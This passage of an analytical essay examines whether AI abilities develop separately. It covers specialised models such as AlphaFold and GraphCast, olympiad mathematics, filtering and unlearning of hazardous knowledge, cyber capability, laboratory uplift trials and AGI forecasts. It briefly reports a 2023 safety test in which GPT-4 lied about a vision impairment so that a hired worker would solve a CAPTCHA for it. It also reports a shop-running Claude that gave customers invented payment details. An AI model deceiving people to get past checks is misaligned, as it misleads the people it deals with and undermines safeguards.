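Some of Drexler's evidence has a similar problem. In 2017, Google researchers built a translation network in which one component sent pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts specialised in different features of language without anyone assigning them topics, and Drexler takes this as a sign that specialisation is useful. But the researchers trained all the experts together as parts of one network, and no customer could have used one by itself.

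### Reasons to build one system instead

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) is broadly sympathetic to Drexler's claim that AI services could replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before a single system can do nearly all of them. For example, a network might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough for most cases without understanding law as they do.

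He doubts the arrangement would last. People use the same faculties for most of their tasks, so if many services need those faculties too, building them once is more efficient. He also doubts complex tasks divide neatly. While writing his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He can't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the reply.

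Drexler answers that some services coordinate others. Ngo objects that a coordinator able to combine services for any new task would itself need a broad understanding of the world, and so would be a general system by most definitions, however narrow the services under it were. Drexler makes his position hard to refute by counting seamless coordination as one of the services, since the collection of services is then at least as capable as a general system. For the same reason, the collection can't arrive before a general system does.

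Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, attacks a related idea. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that AI systems that act for themselves will outperform "tools" that only give people information. One reason is speed. Amdahl's law says that making a fraction *p* of a process *k* times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

If a person's approval takes half the time of each financial trade, *p* is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, human partners at first added a great deal, but by about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

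Gwern makes a good argument for taking people out of the process, but it doesn't directly support general systems. AlphaZero is a narrow agent, and a chatbot that only answers questions is a general tool. The argument counts against a collection of narrow systems only if people have to pass the work from one to the next, since the delay disappears if software does it.

The objection from cost is more direct. Suppose a specialised model costs *s* to develop, and a general model costs *G* once plus *a* to adapt it to each task. For *n* tasks, the general model is cheaper when *G* + *na* < *ns*, which means

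*n* > *G* / (*s* − *a*).

With invented costs of $500 million for *G*, $5 million for *s* and $100,000 for *a*, the general model is cheaper once there are more than about 100 tasks. Running costs can reverse this. If the general model costs one cent more per use, a service with a billion uses a year pays an extra $10 million annually, twice the cost of developing a specialised model. So if quality is equal, general models will probably be used for the many uncommon tasks, and specialised models will probably remain in use where volume is very high.

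Drexler has a possible reply here too, because he expects AI to automate the development of new services, which would reduce *s*. As *s* approaches *a*, the number of tasks needed to justify a general model grows without limit. So far, though, it is the general model that has made new services cheap.

Drexler acknowledged this about four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one general technology now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. He still thinks his framework fits, because developers adapt general models to particular roles through further training and instructions, but he concedes that large language models significantly weaken his claim that general agents would be more complicated to build. His forecast was more accurate for products than for the models inside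 them. A company can sell a translator and a coding assistant separately, but if both run on the same general model, the general system came before the specialised products.

### Proteins, weather and genomes

Outside language, some specialised systems have been very successful. The best known is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a 2020 contest for predicting protein shapes. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids whose shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2 takes the order of the amino acids and looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines such clues with what it learned from about 170,000 measured structures and outputs a position for each atom.

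The contest's main score averages the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. A prediction with 80%, 92%, 98% and 100% within those distances would score 92.5, and AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

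AlphaFold 2 can't explain its predictions or suggest an experiment. It is also unreliable at predicting the effects of single mutations, and it is less accurate when there are few related proteins to compare. But it was worth deploying. DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins by 2022, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

Weather forecasting is another success. GraphCast, from 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then treats that prediction as the new present and repeats the step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Google DeepMind trained it on 39 years of reconstructed past weather. It beat the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time,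 and made a forecast in under a minute on one chip.

GraphCast needs a description of the current atmosphere, which conventional software assembles from satellites, balloons and weather stations. Researchers who compared leading AI forecasts with the European Centre's physics-based model in 2025 found that the physics-based model still predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better. Such records by definition have no precedent in the past data used to train an AI model. The European Centre put a learned model into daily use in February 2025 but kept running the physics-based one alongside it.

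Genome models are less mature. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in 2025 after training it to predict the next letter in DNA sequences totalling 9.3 trillion letters. Evo 2 can judge a mutation by comparing how probable the DNA sequence is with and without it, on the theory that evolution tends to remove harmful versions. According to Arc, it separated harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with over 90% accuracy. This isn't a diagnosis, because a patient's risk also depends on other genes, family history and age, which Evo 2 doesn't have.

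These models all predict something from scientific data better than an unaided expert could, but none fits neatly under perception, reasoning or physical manipulation. They support the claims about separate training and separate use, but they don't do whole jobs. AlphaFold 2 replaced part of a structural biologist's work, but the biologist still decides which protein is worth studying.

### Two years of olympiad mathematics

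Mathematics allows a fairly direct test of displacement, because Google DeepMind attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad in successive years with different kinds of system. The competition gives some of the world's best school students six problems, worth seven points each.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems. One of them, AlphaProof, works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A language model proposes steps, and a search method taken from AlphaZero explores where they lead. AlphaProof then trains on each proof that passes the check.

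People have written few proofs in Lean, so the developers trained a version of Gemini, Google's general model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into it. This gave AlphaProof 80 million formal statements to practise on, according to Nature Asia (2025). For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also practised during the competition on variations of the problem it was trying to solve. It learned from millions of these variations, according to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025).

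AlphaGeometry 2, which handled the geometry, combines a language model with a program that makes logical deductions about diagrams. It could solve 83% of the olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, and it solved the 2024 geometry problem in 19 seconds.

A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced a gold-medal result for a version of Gemini itself in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The table compares the two attempts. Most of the 2025 details come from Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*.

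| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the problems | Formal language, after people translated them | Ordinary language |
| Time taken | From under a minute to three days per problem | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 28 of 42, one point below gold | 35 of 42, gold |
| Unsolved | Both combinatorics problems | One combinatorics problem |

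The scores differ by one problem, and the problems change every year, so the other rows are better evidence of progress. In 2024, people had to translate each problem into formal language before the systems could start, so the systems didn't do the first step that every student has to take. The grading was also more official in 2025, when the olympiad's coordinators applied the criteria they use for students, as IT-Online reports. Two mathematicians had marked the 2024 solutions for Google DeepMind.

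It is less clear how general the 2025 system was. Willison (2025) calls it a "custom research model", and Google DeepMind had also given it a collection of good solutions and some tips on olympiad problems. But Gemini wasn't a special case, since an experimental OpenAI model solved the same five problems. Two months later, Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Gemini had reached a similar standard in programming, in a contest AlphaProof couldn't have entered. They said this built directly on the mathematics result.

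Specialised systems matched general models on score. Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, also solved five of the six problems in 2025, with proofs in Lean. The advantage of a Lean proof is that nobody has to read it to know that it is valid, whereas a general model's argument in English may contain a plausible mistake. But general models made it unnecessary to build a separate system just to reach that standard.

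The specialised systems reached medal level first, but their lead lasted only a year. They also depended on Gemini, a general model. AlphaProof needed Gemini to produce its training problems, and AlphaGeometry 2's language model was based on Gemini's design. Mathematics is therefore a weak example of narrow systems coming before general ones.

### Why weather forecasting is different

General models haven't displaced specialised weather models in the same way, and the form of the data explains much of the difference. General models are best at reading and writing text. The web contains a huge amount of mathematical text, and a proof is itself a few pages of text. Mathematics also has easily checked answers, which suit reinforcement learning.

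A weather forecast is a very different kind of output from text. GraphCast divides the world into 1,038,240 grid points and predicts 227 numbers for each, including temperature, wind and humidity at many altitudes, or about 236 million numbers for every six-hour step. A language model that wrote 100 numbers a second would need 27 days to write one step, far longer than the six hours it covers. GraphCast produces all the numbers for a step at once, and its design reflects how nearby points influence each other.

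GraphCast and language models differ as much in their training data as in their output. GraphCast learned almost entirely from decades of atmospheric measurements, which language models mostly don't learn from. Training a language model on more books about meteorology wouldn't make up for that. Ngo's argument that shared faculties favour a single system is weak here, because writing an essay and simulating the atmosphere require few of the same faculties.

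If this explanation is right, specialised models should be more vulnerable where their data resembles text. Protein sequences, for example, resemble text because biologists write them as strings of letters. In 2025, OpenAI described a protein-design model that it had made by further training a small version of GPT-4o on protein sequences and biological text. The model was specialised, as Drexler would expect, but it was built from a general one.

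A general model can still run a weather model as a tool. The specialised model then does the forecasting, so general models haven't displaced it, although the user may never see it.

### What training one ability does to others

Correlations between test scores can't settle whether one underlying ability is behind all the others ("deep") or developers improve each ability separately ("contingent"). Experiments that change the training of one ability and measure the others are better evidence.

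In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere trained small language models with and without computer code in the data. Adding code improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on general knowledge by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% improvement would raise a reasoning score of 50 to about 54. Performance on code improved about twelvefold. Training on code therefore improved other abilities, but much less than it improved coding.

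The evidence from mathematics is more mixed. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those with better mathematics scores had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained the same base model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at tasks outside mathematics, while reinforcement learning preserved its other abilities and improved some of them. Whether abilities develop separately thus depends on how developers train a model as well as on what they train it to do.

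Some training also transfers between perception and reasoning. Yunfei Xie and colleagues found in 2025 that training a vision-language model on simple video games such as Snake improved its answers to mathematics questions with pictures. But Chengzhi Liu and colleagues reported the same year that when models reasoned longer about an image, they relied less on it and made up more details. Training a model to reason for longer can evidently fail to improve its perception, and may make it less reliable.

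These results fit Godfrey Thomson's idea of many small, overlapping abilities better than they fit either extreme. In the deep world, training on mathematics should have helped with everything, whatever the method. In the contingent world, training on code shouldn't have helped with ordinary reasoning at all. But most of the experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and transfer may be stronger in larger models.

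### Removing one body of knowledge

Developers can also test separability by removing something from a model, most simply by filtering the training data so that the model never learns it. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, many of them at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, did this with text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The models trained on filtered data did little better than guessing on questions about the removed subject, but showed no noticeable loss on unrelated tests. The gap persisted through a good deal of later training, unlike the gaps produced by earlier methods.

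Anthropic tried something similar in 2025 with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its filter cut the model's margin over random guessing on harmful questions by only about a third, with no significant loss on its tests of general knowledge and coding. Evo 2 is a model trained on genomes rather than language. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model was poor at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses.

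Unlearning is meant to do the same thing by adjusting a model after training. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues published an unlearning method and a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The method reduced one model's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so this removed about 84% of the model's margin over chance. Its average score on a broad test of 57 subjects fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its scores fell more on that test's ordinary questions about virology and computer security.

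Later tests recovered much of the knowledge that unlearning methods had supposedly deleted, which suggests the methods had mostly hidden it. Filtering looks more dependable because the model never acquires the knowledge, but a developer has to decide what to leave out before training an expensive model, and mistakes are costly to correct.

All of these experiments removed knowledge of a subject, which is much easier to isolate than a skill. Few documents discuss a particular class of pathogen, and a filter can identify them. Examples of reasoning appear throughout the training data, so a developer who deleted them all would have little left to train on.

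### Where cyber ability came from

Cyber ability, the skill of finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, is more like reasoning in this respect. A narrow system came first here too. In 2016 a program called Mayhem won a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which machines found, exploited and repaired flaws in simplified software without human help. Mayhem then came last in a contest against teams of people at the DEF CON hacking conference.

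By 2026, general models had gone much further. In April, Anthropic described the security work of Claude Mythos Preview, a general model it had decided not to release widely. The model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It also found one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, on a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In one test using known flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

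Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model for these capabilities, and attributed them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work independently. This explanation is plausible because repairing a flaw and planning an attack involve much of the same work. Both require finding the flaw and understanding what an unexpected input would make the program do.

This is a serious problem for the claim that developers can train one ability without the rest. Anthropic wanted a model that was good at programming and got one that was also good at breaking into computers. A company that reviews only the abilities it meant to train could miss one like this, and if its safety measures start at a set level of ability, it could fail to apply them. But the statement is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. "Not explicitly" could still mean that the millions of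 coding exercises included some security problems, and nobody outside the company can check what the training contained. Coding and hacking are also unusually closely related, so the episode doesn't suggest that better programming will make a model better at controlling a robot hand.

Anthropic has since tried to separate the two. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 later in April, it said it had experimented during training with reducing the model's cyber abilities while improving the others. The new model scored clearly higher than Opus 4.6 on coding and about the same on a test of reproducing known software flaws. These results are consistent with partial success, but without a second version of the model trained normally, there is no way to tell how much of the difference came from the intervention.

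## How people and tools supply a missing capability

A company whose model lacks an ability can connect the model to a calculator, a weather model or a robot arm, or pay a person to do the missing part, instead of waiting for a better model. A model's own abilities are therefore a poor guide to what someone can do with it.

### Models and systems

The jaggedness index compares a model with people working unaided. Morris and colleagues, who proposed it, call this a simplification because both models and people use tools such as search engines and calculators. They suggest also measuring the whole system, which includes the model's tools and interface. The system's profile can differ greatly from the model's. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 37-point gain on the ARC-AGI-3 games came entirely from changing the software around the model.

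A system doesn't automatically get the full benefit of a helper's ability. Suppose a model that needs help has probability *d* of noticing, then probability *c* of giving the helper correct instructions, and a correctly instructed helper has probability *q* of succeeding. The chance that the step works is *d* × *c* × *q*. With values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, that is 77%, although the helper succeeds 95% of the time when instructed correctly.

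A person consulting a model can also do worse than the model would alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, but models working alone often did better than the beginners using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, leading experts averaged 22%, beginners with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55 to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

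### The weakest step

Suppose a household robot has to see a mug, plan where to put it and move it there. It succeeds at seeing 99% of the time, at planning 99% of the time and at moving 50% of the time. If the failures are independent, its chance of completing the job is the product of the three rates, or about 49%.

| Change | Perception | Reasoning | Handling | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
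| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 49.0% |
| Perfect reasoning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 49.5% |
| A person does the handling | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 93.1% |
| The robot gets five attempts at handling | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94.9% |

Perfecting an ability with success rate *p* multiplies the overall success rate by 1/*p*. Perfect reasoning would multiply the robot's success rate by only 1.01, an increase of half a percentage point, while perfect handling would double it. Whether the failures are independent hardly matters with these numbers, since the robot would succeed 50% of the time if they overlapped as much as possible and 48% if they never overlapped.

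The last row assumes that the robot can tell when it has failed, that failures do no damage, and that each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. Trying again doesn't help a robot that drops the same mug for the same reason every time, and the robot can't try again if the mug breaks.

A similar limit applies to speed. Suppose a ten-hour job consists of eight hours of analysis and two hours of manual work. If AI makes the analysis a hundred times faster, the analysis takes under five minutes, but the whole job still takes about two hours and five minutes. That makes the job about 4.8 times faster, as Amdahl's law predicts. Making the analysis another hundred times faster would raise that figure only to 5.0, whereas halving the manual work instead would raise it to 9.3. Handoffs between AI and people can also add delay. An hour's wait for a technician would reduce the speedup from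 4.8 times to 3.2.

### Laboratories that models can run

Automated laboratories are the clearest case of machines giving a model the ability to manipulate objects. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review several examples in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The Coscientist system used GPT-4 to design, run and improve chemical reactions on automated equipment. BioMARS, which combines language and vision models with a two-armed robot, grew cells about as well as people did by hand. In three further experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts that made a liquid-handling robot assemble DNA with the expected sequences.

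The largest case comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that runs automated laboratories. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make a protein from the contents of broken-up cells. GPT-5 wrote recipes for plates with 384 wells, and a checking program rejected any design that the equipment couldn't carry out. The equipment supplied both manipulation and perception, as robot arms moved the plates between instruments that dispensed liquids, kept the reactions warm and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 then received the results as data, suggested explanations and designed the next batch.

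The laboratory tested 29,527 recipes in six rounds over six months. The best one produced the protein at $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier published recipe. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), attributes the 40% saving to an "AI-driven autonomous lab".

In the GPT-5 protein experiment, people prepared the chemicals, loaded and unloaded the machines, and changed some solutions to make dispensing more accurate. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, that people also chose the problem and set the limits of the search. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. But people had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract,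 so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.

The $422 figure comes from reactions in small tubes, where people ran the retests by hand. In the robot-filled plates, the same recipe yielded about a tenth as much protein per litre. The $698 figure is the one the earlier group published, so the gap between the two figures reflects differences in materials as well as in the recipe.

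GPT-5 still made a real contribution. Before it saw the earlier group's paper, it had proposed replacing an expensive ingredient with a cheaper one, a change central to that group's own record. According to Buntz, only two of its 480 plates had basic design flaws. In one, a unit conversion error had filled the wells with only two sugars.

The task suited the available machines because nearly every step was moving measured amounts of liquid between standard containers. Toner makes the same point about materials science, where a machine can mix a candidate compound and measure its properties automatically. In her husband's chemistry research, by contrast, some of the equipment is improvised. One piece had a takeaway container taped to it on her last visit, and he builds parts in a machine shop, works out why they don't quite fit and builds new ones.

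### General models with specialist tools

General models can also use specialised science models to make predictions they can't make themselves. Researchers at Stanford built a "Virtual Lab" of language-model agents that play roles such as lead scientist and biologist. When the researchers asked for molecules that would bind to new variants of the COVID-19 virus, the agents decided to design nanobodies, which are smaller than ordinary antibodies. They then chose specialised software and wrote the code to connect it. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) reports that the agents designed 92 candidates in a few days, compared with weeks or months for a human researcher. Scientists at Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, tested the candidates in the laboratory, and two bound well to both the newer variants and the original virus.

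Besides being unable to do physical work, the agents didn't know what equipment Biohub had, suggested impractical experiments, and agreed with one another too readily. Biohub's scientists therefore had to judge which suggestions were worth following as well as carry them out.

Anthropic has reported that Claude designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 chosen targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, but Anthropic published the results itself. A study from the research organisation RAND was more cautious. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could manage their initial interactions with biological tools, and called for separate tests of whether agents can design anything useful.

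Scientists report saving a lot of time on parts of their projects. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said that Claude Science, Anthropic's software for researchers, ran a brain-tumour analysis in about a tenth of the usual time. His group then checked the results by hand, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab*. If the analysis had taken half of a project's time, the whole project would finish only about 1.8 times faster, not counting the checks. In *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie reports that other scientists praised many of the software's features but said its reasoning needed work.

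Deciding who deserves credit for a joint result can be difficult. In September 2026 Anthropic said that AI agents at its biology laboratory had discovered an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that describing the work as "Claude-led" has caused controversy. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

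### Agents that hire people

A model can also make up for a missing ability by asking a stranger for help. In the best-known early case, a 2023 safety test, the missing ability was perception. GPT-4 needed to pass a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle meant to keep software out of websites, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. GPT-4 had help from the researchers, who had pointed it towards TaskRabbit and carried out its actions on the site.

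In 2025 Anthropic let Claude manage a small shop in its office. Claude set prices and chose the stock, and people filled the fridge. Toner recounts that Claude ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss and sometimes gave customers an invented payment address. It also told an employee that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Restocking was easy to delegate to people, but most of the problems came from Claude's lack of judgement, which nobody made up for.

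On RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, people list their skills and hourly rates, and software agents can search the list, send instructions and offer payment. The site attracted wide publicity and many more would-be workers than jobs. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered his services for two days and earned nothing. One task from an agent, delivering flowers to Anthropic, turned out to be marketing for an AI start-up. The site shows that an agent can order physical work, but there seems to be no independent count of completed errands. People also set up many of the agents and chose what to advertise, so it is often unclear whether the software or its owner was doing the hiring.

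### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on combining AI's knowledge with human hands is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026). Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the ordinary internet, and the other 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

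The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with a list of goals but no protocols and no training except in safety. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus not known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues had committed in advance to a primary endpoint of completing the middle three. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them. The models ran without the filters that normally block hazardous requests, so those filters can't explain the result.

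In a study by Hong and colleagues, four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. AI's clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). More people also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps with AI than without it.

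Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint.

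The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With the success rates that occurred, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Outside forecasters had also expected a large benefit, predicting that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's researchers wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

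### Whether hand skill explains the result

One popular explanation is that the models supplied the knowledge but the participants lacked the hand skill to use it. Suppose a participant finds the right plan with probability *k* and carries it out correctly with probability *m*, so that the chance of success is *km*. Both groups were beginners, so *m* should be about the same in each. The ratio between the groups' success rates is then

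*k*₁*m* / *k*₂*m* = *k*₁ / *k*₂,

and hand skill cancels out. If AI had doubled *k* from 0.4 to 0.8 and *m* was only 0.1, about six people would have succeeded with AI and three without. Clumsiness would make that doubling hard to detect in a group of this size, but it wouldn't turn it into a tie. A real ratio near one would mean that the models hadn't improved participants' plans much, or had made their handwork worse.

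The results for individual tasks also fit poorly with the hand-skill explanation. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half the participants managed it without AI, and AI seemed to help most with this task. Assembling DNA begins with a choice that people can make entirely on a computer, yet it was the only task that fewer people finished with AI than without.

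*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' chats and notebooks, found that many apparent failures at the bench had begun with a wrong plan. In the original records, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right DNA pieces and only 12 had finished the task, which suggested that 44 had failed at the bench. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so 27 of the 44 had the wrong pieces or an unsuitable method, and the models had often given wrong advice. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

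Hand skill still mattered, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed anyway. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, presumably because video shows movements better than text can describe them. The participants' inexperience with AI may also have mattered. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, and beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. But people who used the models more, or sent them more photographs, were no more successful at growing cells.

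Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found and handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan, and had succeeded as often as the 29 who did, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, since people who chose the wrong pieces may also have been worse at lab work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

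Only a new trial could test that estimate, and no later randomised trial of AI help in a wet laboratory seems to have appeared by November 2026. The earlier trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it ran. METR's post proposes such trials about twice a year, with several models in each.

### Lasting dependence or cheap help

Toner expects combinations of people and AI to remain important for quite a long time, because people can make up for whatever AI does badly. She doubts that AI can replace even the advice of experienced laboratory scientists. A senior colleague of her husband's in Germany could in theory have helped him over a video call, which would make the work "cognitive" by the usual definition. But that advice would have drawn on 40 or 50 years of building and repairing equipment, and she finds it hard to imagine an AI doing well without such experience.

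The opposite view is that the missing capability can be hired cheaply. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio comes close to this view in a warning about misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that "tacit knowledge", meaning skill that is hard to put into words, covers abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
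|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and keeping samples sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local equipment | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Laboratory scientists estimated these times rather than measuring them. The trial partly supports the estimates at the top of the table, because most participants learned to grow cells within eight weeks. Very few completed the whole sequence, though, so learning each technique quickly doesn't mean a beginner can soon combine them. Toner's German scientist belongs in the bottom row. The two views are therefore mostly about different skills, and which one applies to a job depends on what the job requires.

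Price also matters. In the mug example, a person's help raised the success rate by 44 percentage points, so if a completed job is worth $20, that help is worth up to about $8.80. But a person who comes to move the mug can also see it and knows where it goes, so the robot's other abilities add almost nothing. Hiring someone for physical work makes most sense when the AI supplies something that person lacks, such as the design of a protein. Automation may lower the price of laboratory work further. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* that automation can produce ten times as much data per dollar, though his company sells the service.

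People hired to help an AI are fast enough for some jobs and too slow for others. GPT-5's protein reactions ran for about 20 hours, so a few minutes of loading made little difference. But if a glass is slipping from a robot's fingers, hired help can't arrive in time to catch it.

An agent can pay a stranger online to do a job more easily than it can trust them to do it properly. The stranger can refuse, cheat or ask what the job is for, and the agent may have only a photograph to show that the job is done. Checking is easy if the result is a delivered parcel or a DNA sequence that a machine can read. It is much harder if the worker has to report what went wrong with an experiment, because an agent that has never handled the equipment can't easily tell a careful report from a careless one.

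Even where help is cheap, an AI system that needs it still depends on people, though perhaps not on any particular person. If a technician who loads plates leaves, the laboratory can hire another within weeks. But when a project relies on one scientist's 40 years of laboratory experience, replacing her takes longer, and she can stop the work by quitting.

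## How forecasts change when capabilities have different dates

A forecast of when AI will match people depends on which human abilities the forecaster counts. If physical work counts, the date can't be earlier than the arrival of competent robots, which aren't needed for work done on a screen. Forecasters usually give these dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition, so two people can give AGI dates ten years apart while agreeing about when every individual ability will arrive.

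### Definitions with and without physical work

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed scoring AI on ten equally weighted abilities, where 100% is the level of a well-educated adult. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Perception therefore makes up a fifth of the score, and physical manipulation isn't included. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025).

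Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 and came out 29 months later, and a straight line through the two reaches 95% around September 2028. But both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, meaning they couldn't keep learning after training. A model with full marks on everything else would score only 90%, so Khoja's forecast depends on a breakthrough in memory. He and Hiscott think one is within reach, but they call memory the most uncertain of the remaining gaps.

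Adding physical manipulation as an eleventh ability would barely change today's scores. If GPT-5 scored zero on it, its total would fall from 57% to 52%. But the date when a model first reaches 100% could be much later, because a model with full marks on the original ten abilities would score only 91% until it could also control a robot well.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), also leaves out physical work. It counts AI as AGI when it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, so the experts' implied chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40%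 than to 50%.

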